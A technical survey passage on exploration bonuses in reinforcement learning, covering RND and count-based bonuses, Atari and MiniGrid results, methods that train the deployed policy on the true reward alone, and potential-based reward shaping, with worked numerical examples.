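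"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tentatively attributes the agent's repeated jumps over the skull to the difficulty of reaching dangerous positions. These positions are rare in the agent's past experience, so the predictor remains bad at them. RND's bonus measures how unfamiliar a screen is, not how uncertain its value is. After a hundred jumps, the agent has good evidence that jumping over the skull earns no points, but a slightly different arrangement of player and skull can still look new.

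The same mismatch can make the bonus too small elsewhere. To finish the first level, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, which means giving up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, so the agent rarely tried saving them. Changing the bonus weight can't fix both problems, since a lower weight would make the agent even less likely to save keys.

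Two details of their method may encourage the dancing. The agent's estimate of future bonuses continues past "game over", so it loses little bonus by dying, although dying does end the true reward. The method also divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its total, which keeps the bonus on a consistent scale. If all the prediction errors halve and the running estimate catches up, the bonus returns to its earlier size. This rescaling can slow the bonus's decline, although Burda and colleagues describe the bonus as disappearing over time.

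Despite the dancing, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, more than three times as many as PPO without a bonus. The dancing lowers the score when it leads the agent to ignore rewards within reach, or to die while there are still rewards to collect.

### Wandering after the task is solved

Even a bonus that shrinks as intended can still affect the policy when training ends. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, trained agents in small mazes with a bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state and β is the bonus weight. These agents found the goal quickest, but late in training they still tended to leave the direct route.

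An agent can keep wandering because the remaining bonuses can be worth as much as the goal. On three of the five maps, the bonus weight β was 1 and the reward for reaching the goal was at most about 1. After 10,000 visits to every state, the bonus is still 0.01 per step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, collecting it forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the bonuses. A time limit on episodes would lower this total, but reducing it to 0.05 through training alone would take four million visits to each state. More training eventually stops the wandering, and a smaller bonus weight shortens the training needed.

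### Bonuses across 60 Atari games

These cases do not show how often a bonus does more harm than good. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) examined this across 60 Atari games. Its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but few comparisons have been as broad.

All the agents used Rainbow, a learner that estimates action values and combines several improvements to earlier methods. Taïga and colleagues gave every agent except the baseline one of four bonuses: RND, ICM, or pseudo-counts from one of two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge without changing Rainbow's own settings, trained for 200 million frames, and averaged the results over five runs. The baseline explored only by the ε-greedy rule, which the other agents also used.

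The table gives average scores at the end of training for some of the games. An earlier classification lists the first four as hard to explore, with sparse rewards, and the last three as easy.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 |
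| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 |
| Up 'n Down | 38,976 | 22,559 | 14,959 | 21,800 | 24,751 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 12,396 | 11,595 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 |

Every bonus beat ε-greedy on Montezuma's Revenge. On the other six hard games with sparse rewards, Taïga and colleagues saw no advantage, and ε-greedy clearly scored higher on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by roughly as much on others, and hard games did not benefit more than easy ones.

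RND scored about a fifth as much as ε-greedy on Chopper Command, and every bonus cut the score on Up 'n Down by more than a third. The reason is unclear from the scores. The agents may have pursued the bonus at the expense of points, or the changing reward may have made learning less stable. The study's main summary also used the area under the learning curve, which includes points lost while exploring, so it does not measure the final policy alone.

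The averages are also noisy. On Private Eye, the PixelCNN agent's average fell from 26,765 halfway through training to 12,211 at the end, while the ε-greedy agent's rose from 12,285 to 26,039.

To see whether tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had caused the poor results, Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five other games. The best bonus weight fell to a fifth of its earlier value for CTS and stayed the same for RND. Both still helped little except on a few games. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, apart from RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and some scores fell. Taïga and colleagues suggest that the bonus may collapse after a while, leaving agents unable to explore further.

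Bonuses may still be useful when exploration is hard. These games were classified as hard when weaker learners failed on them with ε-greedy, and Rainbow no longer fails on several of them. In experiments by Burda and colleagues, PPO scored 0 on Venture without a bonus and 1,859 with RND. Rainbow scored 1,592 without a bonus. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) had also reported rapid progress on Venture with a pseudo-count bonus and an older learner. Rainbow replays important experiences more often, and Taïga and colleagues think this may provide some of the same benefit as a bonus. No method achieved a positive average score on Pitfall!, so that game provides no evidence that ε-greedy is enough.

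NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus, gave the most consistent gains. In an earlier workshop version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues attribute this consistency to NoisyNets optimising the true reward.

### Five small mazes

Scores alone cannot show how a bonus changes behaviour, and on many hard games an agent without a bonus learns too little to provide a comparison. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues therefore chose tasks that an agent can usually learn without one. They used five maps from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds:

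- In DoorKey-8x8, the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to the goal.
- DoorKey-16x16 is the same task on a larger map.
- Empty-16x16 is a bare room with the goal in the far corner.
- FourRooms has four connected rooms, and the starting point and goal change from episode to episode.
- In RedBlueDoors-8x8, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one.

The agent gets a reward only if it succeeds, and a larger one if it takes fewer steps. All the agents used PPO, either alone or with one of three bonuses: the count bonus described above, the entropy of the policy, or ICM. The study also includes a version of each bonus rewritten by generalized reward matching, a method meant to leave the best policy unchanged. Each combination of map and method had ten runs, with the bonus weight tuned by hand. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues report 20.48 million frames of training, but their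 settings of 1,000 rollouts, 16 parallel environments and 128 frames multiply to 2.05 million.

On DoorKey-8x8, the agent without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, which lowered its average return to about 0.78. Agents trained with the count bonus or ICM reached the best return, about 0.95, sooner and more reliably, while the agent with the entropy bonus also failed in two runs. On RedBlueDoors, the agent without a bonus again failed twice, the agents with the count bonus or ICM succeeded in all ten runs, and the agent with the entropy bonus settled on a poor policy.

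These differences in reliability are weak evidence. If a bonus made no difference and two of 20 runs were bound to fail, both failures would fall in the no-bonus group 24% of the time. The results on DoorKey-16x16 are somewhat stronger evidence. PPO with the count bonus solved it in four of ten runs, while PPO alone never did, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

In FourRooms, by contrast, average return was lower than the baseline's with all three ordinary bonuses, though only slightly with the count bonus. The bonuses did not even make agents cover more of the map. With ICM or the entropy bonus, agents searched too much within rooms and moved between them too little. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suspect that the bonus distracted agents from the goal.

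This explanation is doubtful for the entropy bonus. Its weight on FourRooms was 0.00001. With six actions, the earlier bound of c·ln A/(1−γ) limits the loss it can cause under exact optimisation to about 0.002. On RedBlueDoors, the weight was 0.000001 and the limit is 0.0002. Unless the code scaled up the bonus before applying the weight, it was far too small to make a poor policy optimal, and failed training and chance are more likely causes.

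The study compares the agents' behaviour using policy divergence. After training, each agent runs for 5,000 steps on ten versions of the map. Policy divergence is the absolute difference between the number of steps that the agents with and without the bonus spend on each square, summed over all squares and divided by 5,000. It is 0 if both agents spend the same time on every square and 2 if they visit no squares in common. Half the value is the share of steps that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other, so a divergence of 0.40 corresponds to 20% of its steps.

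| Map | Count | Count, rewritten | Entropy | Entropy, rewritten | ICM | ICM, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8x8 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Empty-16x16 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RedBlueDoors-8x8 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

A high divergence does not mean that a policy is bad. In the empty room, an agent can follow the top wall and then the right one, or the left wall and then the bottom one. The second route takes one extra turn, so the returns are almost equal, but the divergence is about 1.9 because the routes meet only at the ends. Agents trained with the entropy bonus had a divergence of 0.77 on this map because they mostly took the top route, which is the best one, while the baseline sometimes took the bottom route.

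Two baseline runs without a bonus would also differ from each other. The study gives no figure for that difference, so it isn't clear how much of the divergence in the table comes from the bonuses.

### Testing a trained policy

A designer can combine these methods to test any policy trained with a bonus. The first step is to measure the true reward by freezing the policy, switching off the bonus and running new episodes under deployment conditions. If the bonus was part of the reward, switching it off changes only the score. But some bonuses directly influence the choice of action, and switching one of these off also changes the agent's behaviour, so scores from training can be misleading. From the new episodes the designer learns the policy's true value, but not whether a better policy exists or why a score is low.

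The designer should then train the same learner without a bonus, for just as long and with as many runs, and look at each run individually. On DoorKey-8x8, the baseline's average of 0.78 mostly reflected two failed runs, so the bonus affected reliability more than the quality of a successful policy. A baseline that learns nothing, as on DoorKey-16x16, cannot reveal distortion, because almost any policy would beat it. A baseline can also get stuck at the same mediocre policy as the agent with the bonus.

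Next comes a sweep of the bonus weight, including zero, while recording how much bonus the final policy still collects. Suppose it gives these averages per episode, with the bonus already multiplied by its weight:

| Bonus weight | True value | Bonus collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With exact optimisation, raising the bonus weight can never increase the true value, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.92 means the bonus is helping training find better policies. At a weight of 1, the policy loses at least 0.22 compared with the best one found, and it collects enough bonus to account for that loss. If it had collected only 0.05, the bonus could account for at most 0.05 of the loss, and the designer would need to look for a fault in training to explain the rest.

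A sweep with few runs per weight can be misleading, because the best average may be partly luck. The designer should repeat the winning setting with new random seeds. The best weight also may not carry over to other tasks. In the MiniGrid study, the best weight for the count bonus was 1 on some maps and 0.01 on others. A sweep also won't reveal a distortion that is present at every weight tested.

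While measuring the late bonus, the designer should freeze any network that computes it, so that the test episodes don't reduce it. It helps to record both the raw prediction error and the rescaled bonus. The agent was trained on the rescaled bonus, which may stay level while the raw error falls. A raw error that stays high in one place after many visits suggests noise.

As the earlier bounds showed, a small late bonus does not guarantee a good policy, and a large one may be harmless. When bonuses continue past the end of the game, as in RND, the total bonus from one episode does not bound the loss, because it omits later bonuses that influenced the agent.

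Finally, the designer should look at where the agent spends its time, using maps of its position or recordings. Burda and colleagues discovered their agent dancing with skulls by watching it play. The agent's behavior is most informative after it has collected the last reward it can reliably get, and when it is near hazards or anything random. The designer can also add a source of static to a copy of the training environment, train an agent there, and see whether it stays near the static. This test detects the textbook failure but may miss the effects of subtler noise, such as a sticky action at the edge of a room.

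Maps of position leave out the order of events. An agent that fails the task by opening the blue door before the red one may produce nearly the same map as an agent that opens them in the correct order. To judge an unusual pattern, the designer also needs to know the true score and how much runs without a bonus vary.

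## Training the deployed policy on the true reward alone

A learner needs the bonus to collect useful data, but the designer can still choose the deployed policy using the true reward alone. The simplest way is to remove the bonus before training ends. More elaborate methods estimate the reward and the bonus separately, or train two policies.

### Fading out the bonus

With a bonus schedule, the learner maximises r + c_t·b at step t, where r is the true reward, b is the exploration bonus, and c_t is a weight that shrinks during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this form and warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy.

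The bias can disappear before the bonus weight reaches zero. In the earlier maze, one route has a true value of 1.0 and a bonus of 0.1, and the other has 0.8 and 0.4. The first route has the higher training total once the weight is below 2/3. If the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 900,000 steps, it reaches 2/3 at step 300,000. But the designer doesn't know these values in advance, so it is safer to reduce the weight to zero.

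The bonus must not fade to zero before the agent has found the reward. A count-based bonus stays large wherever the agent has little data, but a time-based schedule removes the bonus everywhere at once. An agent that hasn't reached the goal by then has nothing left to guide it. Even an agent that has reached it may abandon the best action too early, as in Kolter and Ng's bandit.

Training also has to continue after the bonus is removed, because the value estimates still contain it. Suppose the learner moves its estimate of an action's value 1% of the way towards each new reward. After 300 more tries of that action, the estimate still contains about 5% of the old bonus. Tasks with many steps take longer, because each estimate also depends on estimates for later states, which contain old bonuses too.

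Stored data can prolong the problem, because many learners keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual method computes the bonus when the learner collects a transition and stores the sum of the bonus and the true reward. If the buffer holds a million transitions and the learner adds one per step, the last old bonus leaves the buffer a million steps after the designer switches the bonus off. Storing the true reward on its own avoids this.

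Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tested fading out the RND bonus linearly on Atari games. Overall, this did better than a constant weight. It gave no visible improvement on the games where RND beats having no bonus, but the confidence intervals there are very wide. A single schedule is also unlikely to suit every task. In Carnival, a method that adjusts the bonus weight automatically increased it towards the end of training, and the score jumped at the same time.

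### Separate value functions

With two value functions, the designer can switch exploration off immediately. In *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2018), the extended version of a 2008 paper, the learner separately estimates the expected total true reward, Qʳ, and the expected total bonus, Qᵉ, for each state and action. During training, the learner takes the action with the highest Qʳ + κQᵉ, where κ is the bonus weight.

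Planning carries both estimates back from later states to earlier ones, so a distant bonus still attracts the learner. Setting κ to zero removes the bonus at once, because Qʳ contains no old bonuses that need to fade. Qʳ can also converge even if Qᵉ keeps changing.

In Szita and Lőrincz's algorithm, the learner computes both estimates as if it will keep choosing actions by their sum, so Qʳ may not be the value of the best policy. Suppose action A leads to a state with two options, one worth 1.0 with no bonus and the other worth 0.8 with a bonus of 0.4. The learner chooses the second option, so it records a Qʳ of 0.8 for A. If action B ends the episode with a reward of 0.9, a learner whose bonus has just been switched off chooses B, although A followed by the first option would earn 1.0. To correct this, it has to recompute Qʳ as if it will choose by Qʳ alone from now on. This learner has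 a model of its environment, so the correction takes some computation but no new data.

The optimistic initial model algorithm begins with one imaginary visit to every state-action pair, each leading to an imaginary state like the one in R-MAX, with a reward of R_max per step. After n real tries of an action in a state, the model's probability of reaching the imaginary state is 1/(n+1), so the optimism fades roughly as 1/n.

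Szita and Lőrincz proved that, with high probability, the learner is within ε of optimal at all but a polynomial number of steps. R_max has to grow as ε gets smaller, so their result is consistent with Kolter and Ng's theorem about bonuses that shrink too fast. The required R_max is impractically large. It is about 30 million with five states, two actions, a largest real reward of 1, γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

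The experiments used much smaller values. On a 50×50 maze with decoy goals in two corners, the algorithm learned a policy with 99.8% of the best value in all 20 runs, after about 31,000 steps. The most reliable competitor did so in 18 runs and took about 66,000 steps.

Separate value functions for the task reward and the bonus are not enough when the policy is its own network, as it often is in deep reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), for example, one network estimates only future RND bonuses, and the policy maximises a weighted sum of that estimate and the estimate of future task reward. The designer can drop the bonus estimate, but the policy network has already learned to maximise the sum and needs more training to maximise task reward alone. Whitney and colleagues tried a similar design, with two value functions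 and one policy that maximised their sum, and it never did better than an ordinary bonus.

### Exploring before the reward is known

If only the final policy depends on the true reward, the learner can explore without knowing that reward. In reward-free exploration, the learner first collects data with the bonus as its only reward. The designer then reveals the true reward, and the learner computes a policy from the stored data without collecting more.

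Wu, Braverman and Yang (2022), in *Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two guarantees. Under the stronger one, the policy's value loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, even if an adversary picks the reward function after seeing how the learner explored. The weaker one, for task-agnostic exploration, covers only reward functions that don't depend on the learner's exploration. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states for the stronger guarantee and linearly for the weaker one. Both need on the order of 1/ε² episodes in the worst case, so halving the permitted loss takes four times as many.

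The worst case involves actions that are almost equally good. Suppose the designer knows a number ρ such that, in every state, each action is either optimal or worse by at least ρ. Wu and colleagues use ρ in UCB-Clip, which plans for the largest total bonus, as UCBVI would with all rewards set to zero. UCB-Clip sets the main term of the bonus to zero once that term falls below ρ/(2H), because by then the learner has enough data to tell the best action from the others and can explore elsewhere.

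For the weaker guarantee, UCB-Clip needs on the order of

H³SA/(ρε) + H⁴S²A/ε

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε now only doubles the number. Take the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, where the total reward is at most 20, and let ρ be 0.1. For ε = 1, the formula gives 67 million episodes, compared with 70 million without knowledge of the gap. For ε = 0.01, it gives about 7 billion compared with 70 billion. The gap therefore saves a lot only when the designer needs a nearly perfect policy.

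No algorithm can avoid the factor of 1/ε, because some important states may be hard to reach. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and ε is 0.001, and the learner reaches one state in only 1% of episodes. A wrong action there reduces the return by 0.1, or 0.001 per episode on average, so the learner can't ignore it. It needs roughly 1/ρ² = 100 visits to identify the best action, which takes about 10,000 episodes. With a simulator that can start from any state, the learner could collect the same samples directly, and the number needed wouldn't depend on ε.

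If the designer overestimates the gap, the bound on the loss rises by Hρ. In the example, Hρ is 2, a tenth of the largest possible total.

The bonus still has some influence on UCB-Clip's final policy. In the planning phase, the algorithm adds an optimistic bonus to the revealed reward, computes a policy from the data available at each past episode, and returns one of these policies at random. The loss is small because exploration has already made the bonuses small on average.

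Reward-free exploration also has to cover parts of the environment that turn out not to matter. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), agents learned a model of the environment from stored data and used the model to train a task policy. On two difficult tasks, making a simulated four-legged robot run and picking up and placing an object, agents that had only pure exploration data did much worse than agents with task-oriented data. Many of the exploratory trajectories were irrelevant to the task and interfered with learning it.

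### DEEP: two policies and one set of data

A learner with access to the true reward during training can use it to decide where exploration is worthwhile. Whitney and colleagues do this in Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies (DEEP), which trains a task policy on the true reward and an exploration policy on the bonus, both from the same replay buffer. This requires off-policy learning, in which a policy learns from another policy's actions.

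During training, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the product of the two policies' probabilities:

β(a|s) ∝ π_task(a|s) · π_explore(a|s)

Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the task policy, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under the exploration policy. The products of each action's two probabilities are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, so the agent takes the middle action 43% of the time and each of the others 29%. It rarely takes an action that has a probability near zero under either policy. After training, the designer deploys only the task policy.

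The buffer stores true rewards, and DEEP recomputes the bonus whenever it updates the exploration policy. It also updates that policy faster than usual and gives high values to rarely tried actions. These choices could make an ordinary learner's behaviour on the task unstable, but DEEP's exploration policy doesn't need to be stable.

Whitney and colleagues showed the effect of the bonus most clearly in a 40×40 grid with one goal. They gave every learner 20 episodes from a skilled policy, so no learner had to find the goal on its own. Double DQN, a standard method for learning action values, soon found the best route without a bonus. With a bonus of 1/√N added to its reward, it kept exploring instead. DEEP's task policy learned as fast as Double DQN without the bonus, even though DEEP explored far more of the grid than Double DQN did with the bonus.

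As in the small mazes, the count bonus shrinks slowly. Trying all four actions 100 times in each of the 1,600 squares takes 640,000 steps and still leaves a bonus of 0.1.

They then tested simulated robots on four tasks, each in its original form and in a version with sparse rewards and a narrower range of starting positions. All the agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for continuous actions, with eight runs per setting. Adding the bonus to the reward clearly hurt performance on two of the original tasks and made no difference on the other two. DEEP matched the agent without a bonus or did slightly better. On the sparse versions, adding the bonus to the reward helped on two tasks and hurt on two, while DEEP did best overall.

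These comparisons don't isolate the effect of having two policies, because DEEP also explores faster. Its task policy also still gets a small bonus, since SAC rewards randomness. Wide exploration can also waste time. In a long hallway with a tiny goal near the start, SAC's random movements found the goal sooner than DEEP did.

### Decoupled reinforcement learning

In DEEP, the task policy helps choose actions during training. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022), only the exploration policy chooses actions during training. It maximises r + λb, where λ is the bonus weight. The exploitation policy learns from the resulting data using the true reward alone.

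One version trains the exploitation policy with DQN, which can learn directly from the exploration policy's data. The others use A2C or PPO, policy-gradient methods that normally train a policy on its own actions. To correct for the difference, these versions multiply each update by the exploitation policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the exploration policy's probability of taking it. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the update is multiplied by nine.

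Schäfer and colleagues tested whether training the deployed policy on the true reward alone makes the size of the bonus less important. They tried nine bonus weights from 0.01 to 100 in two small environments. In one of them, DeepSea, the reward lies in the far corner of a grid, so exploring also leads the agent towards the reward. The exploitation policies trained there with A2C and DQN came close to the best return at almost every weight, while ordinary agents did badly at many of the large weights.

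Decoupling removes the bonus from the final policy's objective, but it can't supply data that the exploration policy never collected. In Hallway, the agent has to find a goal and then stay there, which conflicts with exploring. If the bonus is too small, the agent never finds the goal, and if it is too large, the agent hardly ever stays. All the methods depended heavily on the bonus weight, and none learned at the extremes.

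The study also varied how quickly the bonus decays, with similar results. For the count bonus, it did this by changing how much each visit adds to the count, which largely repeated the test of varying the bonus's weight. If every visit adds k and the count starts at zero, the bonus after n visits is 1/√(kn), which is the ordinary bonus with a weight of 1/√k. The ICM experiments, which varied the learning rate of the prediction network, are better evidence about decay.

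The table gives the average return over all of training for agents with a count bonus. The numbers in the Hallway row labels are how many squares lie to the left and right of the goal. The decoupled agents' exploration policy was trained with A2C and the bonus, like the agent in the first column.

| Task | A2C | Decoupled, A2C | Decoupled, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, side 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
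| DeepSea, side 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea, side 24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Hallway, 10 and 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Hallway, 20 and 20 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway, 30 and 0 | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |

Some exploitation policies learned in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agent. But the averages come from five runs, and decoupling worsened results about as often as it improved them. The DQN version failed on every Hallway task.

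### EIPO: setting the weight automatically

Extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO) keeps a policy trained on the true reward as a benchmark for the mixed policy, which is trained with the bonus. Chen and colleagues start by requiring the mixed policy to maximise J + B only among policies with the highest achievable true value J. The bonus could then only break ties between equally good policies, so the value loss would be zero.

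Nobody knows the highest achievable value in advance, so EIPO compares the mixed policy with a task-only policy that it trains at the same time. It replaces the constraint with a penalty α, so the mixed policy maximises (1 + α)J + B, which is the same as weighting the bonus by 1/(1 + α). By the two-line proof for known transitions, the best policy for this objective loses at most (B(π̂) − B(π*))/(1 + α) in true reward.

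EIPO then adjusts α by

α ← α − step size × (J of the mixed policy − J of the task-only policy)

The value of α rises when the mixed policy earns less true reward than the task-only policy and falls when it earns more. A higher α gives the bonus less influence.

In the maze, suppose α starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The mixed policy takes the route worth 0.8 while the task-only policy has found the one worth 1.0, so each update adds 0.1 to α. After six updates the bonus weight is 0.625, which is below 2/3, and the mixed policy should switch to the better route. But if the task-only policy has also found only the route worth 0.8, α doesn't change, because EIPO can detect a loss only when its task-only policy does better than the mixed policy.

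To save data, EIPO improves one policy while the other collects data, and swaps their roles when the objective stops improving. EIPO estimates each policy's return from the other's data. These estimates are reliable only while the two policies behave similarly, so EIPO limits how much a large difference in their action probabilities can affect an update.

Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small map with a reward at the top and randomly moving dots along the bottom. The dots kept producing an RND bonus. An agent trained with the ordinary bonus did worse than one trained without it, and EIPO did best. Its α fell for the first half million steps and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the reward.

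EIPO was then tested on 61 Atari games with the RND bonus and PPO, using at least five runs per game. The main measure is the probability that one method beats another, averaged over games. Ordinary RND beat PPO without a bonus with probability 0.49, which is about chance. EIPO beat PPO without a bonus with probability 0.65 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67), and beat the linear schedule with probability 0.59. On the games where RND helps, EIPO scored about as well as RND, so its better average didn't come from giving up exploration.

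The measure counts how often a method wins but not by how much. On a smaller set of games, EIPO also did better than RND with a weight tuned for each game, which suggests that changing the weight during training matters. With ICM in place of RND, EIPO's advantage was less consistent. Chen and colleagues suggest that α's starting value and step size may need tuning for each kind of bonus, which would bring back some of the work that EIPO is meant to save.

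### Learning from another policy's data

The main objection to training a separate policy is that it can fail where the data are thin. Suppose that in some state the exploration policy has tried action A 10,000 times and action B only four times. A's value is 1.0. The learner estimates B's value at 1.3, but it is really 0.2. A policy that maximises the estimates chooses B and gets 0.8 less than it would from A. Choosing B during training would soon correct the estimate, but the error may persist if the policy learns only from stored data.

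Schäfer and colleagues saw signs of this problem on a DeepSea grid of side 14, where the correction factors for the exploitation policy became unstable and the return dropped at some of the same points in training. One method of clipping the factors didn't help. When the exploration policy maximised only the bonus, the two policies differed more. The exploitation policy still solved an easy DeepSea grid, even though the exploration policy never earned much reward there. On a harder Hallway task, the exploitation policy's performance appeared to suffer.

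One response is to let the task policy choose some of the actions, as DEEP and EIPO do, so that the data include the task policy's mistakes.

Another approach is to penalise differences between the two policies. Schäfer and colleagues added a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the policies' action probabilities differ, and the returns varied less. However, this can restrict exploration. Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to Atari, and on the games where RND helps, their version had an average score of 1.5 relative to PPO without a bonus, compared with 385 for RND. A likely reason is that the penalty keeps the exploration policy close to a task policy that has found no reward.

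A designer can also make the final policy pessimistic about actions with little data. A simple way is to subtract the uncertainty from each estimate instead of adding it, which gives low estimates like the lower values in a policy certificate. With an uncertainty of 2/√N, action A gets 1.0 − 0.02 = 0.98 and action B gets 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3, so the policy correctly chooses A.

*Offline Retraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma et al., 2023) builds on this approach. An exploration policy first collects data with an RND bonus. A new policy then learns from all the data, using a pessimistic algorithm and the true reward alone. Successes are often rare in such data, so the method samples them more often. If one transition in 10,000 has a reward and 10% of the training samples come only from those transitions, rewarded transitions appear in training about a thousand times as often as under uniform sampling.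 The exploration policy doesn't train on these reweighted samples, so the reweighting doesn't change its behaviour.

On simulated robot tasks with some existing data, the method raised the average performance of two algorithms by 14% and 26%. On two sparse-reward movement tasks without existing data, it improved a third algorithm by 165%. These gains are measured against the original algorithms, so they include the benefits of both the bonus and the retraining. Mark and colleagues report that the final retraining is critical and that training two policies side by side is not enough. The retraining needs more computation but no further data from the environment.

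Pessimism protects the policy from bad estimates but can't help it find a good action that the data don't contain, so the exploration policy still has to visit the states that the best policy would visit. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* reports that exploratory data cover more states and so can partly make up for an offline agent's inability to correct its mistakes. Purely exploratory data hurt performance on the two difficult tasks, so collecting data with a mixture of task reward and bonus seems safer when the designer already knows the task.

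### Two approaches from 2026

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) takes the separation further by exploring with a tree search instead of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The search uses a measure of uncertainty to head towards unfamiliar states. The abstract reports that this explores about ten times as efficiently as standard bonus methods on hard exploration benchmarks. The method also solved simulated tasks with a robot hand and a four-legged walker from camera images, with sparse rewards and no demonstrations. Searches of this kind usually have to resume from earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with a physical robot.

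Another method avoids the objection about thin data because the policy it deploys collects its own data. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) start with a base policy and make several copies. Each copy takes a few training steps on a different bonus, without the true reward. The algorithm runs the copies, measures how a small change in each one would affect its true reward, and uses this to calculate how to change the base policy so that its copies will earn more true reward after the same steps. The update gives more weight to copies that earn more true reward.

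Cho and Tran illustrate this with a two-parameter policy. The true reward is highest at (0, 0) and the bonus is highest at (0, −2). Suppose each training step on the bonus covers a fifth of the remaining distance to (0, −2). The base policy then moves to (0, 1.125), and two bonus steps from there take the copy to (0, 0.5) and then to (0, 0). The copy, which is the policy to deploy, therefore maximizes the true reward, although the base policy does not.

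The bonus therefore still shapes the final policy, while the true reward determines where the steps on the bonus end up. The method can find the best policy only if some base policy leads to it after the fixed number of steps on one of the bonuses. This is more likely with more bonuses, but they require more data. It is also more likely with fewer steps, but the copies then explore less.

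## Rewriting the bonus so that the best policy stays the same

A designer can also keep one policy and one training reward, and build the bonus so that it cannot change which policy is best. If every policy collects the same total bonus, the error term B(π̂) − B(π*) is zero. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this for bonuses that depend only on the state. Several later methods extend the idea to novelty bonuses, each under its own conditions.

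### Potential-based shaping

A potential function φ assigns a number to every state, for example a higher number to states closer to a goal. In potential-based shaping, a learner that moves from state s to state s′ receives the bonus

b = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

so it gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls. Plain bonuses often omit the payment. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because each approach earned a bonus and riding away again cost nothing.

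The payment makes almost everything cancel. Over N steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γφ(s_N) − φ(s_{N−1})] = γ^N φ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so they cancel. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, γ^N φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, and the total bonus is −φ(s₀) whatever the policy does. The bonus likewise lowers the optimal Q(s,a) at any later state s by φ(s) for every action, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change and the optimal policy stays the same.

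Suppose a learner can walk from A to B to C and back to A, and can also leave from C. Leaving gives a true reward of 5 and ends the episode. All other true rewards are zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer first tries a plain bonus of 1 for each step forward, then a potential of 0 in A, 1 in B, 2 in C and 0 after leaving.

| | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9·1 − 0 = 0.9 |
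| B to C | 1 | 0.9·2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.9·0 − 2 = −2 |
| Leaving from C | 0 | 0.9·0 − 2 = −2 |
| Reward plus bonus for leaving at the first chance | 5.95 | 4.05 |
| Reward plus bonus for circling forever | 7.01 | 0 |

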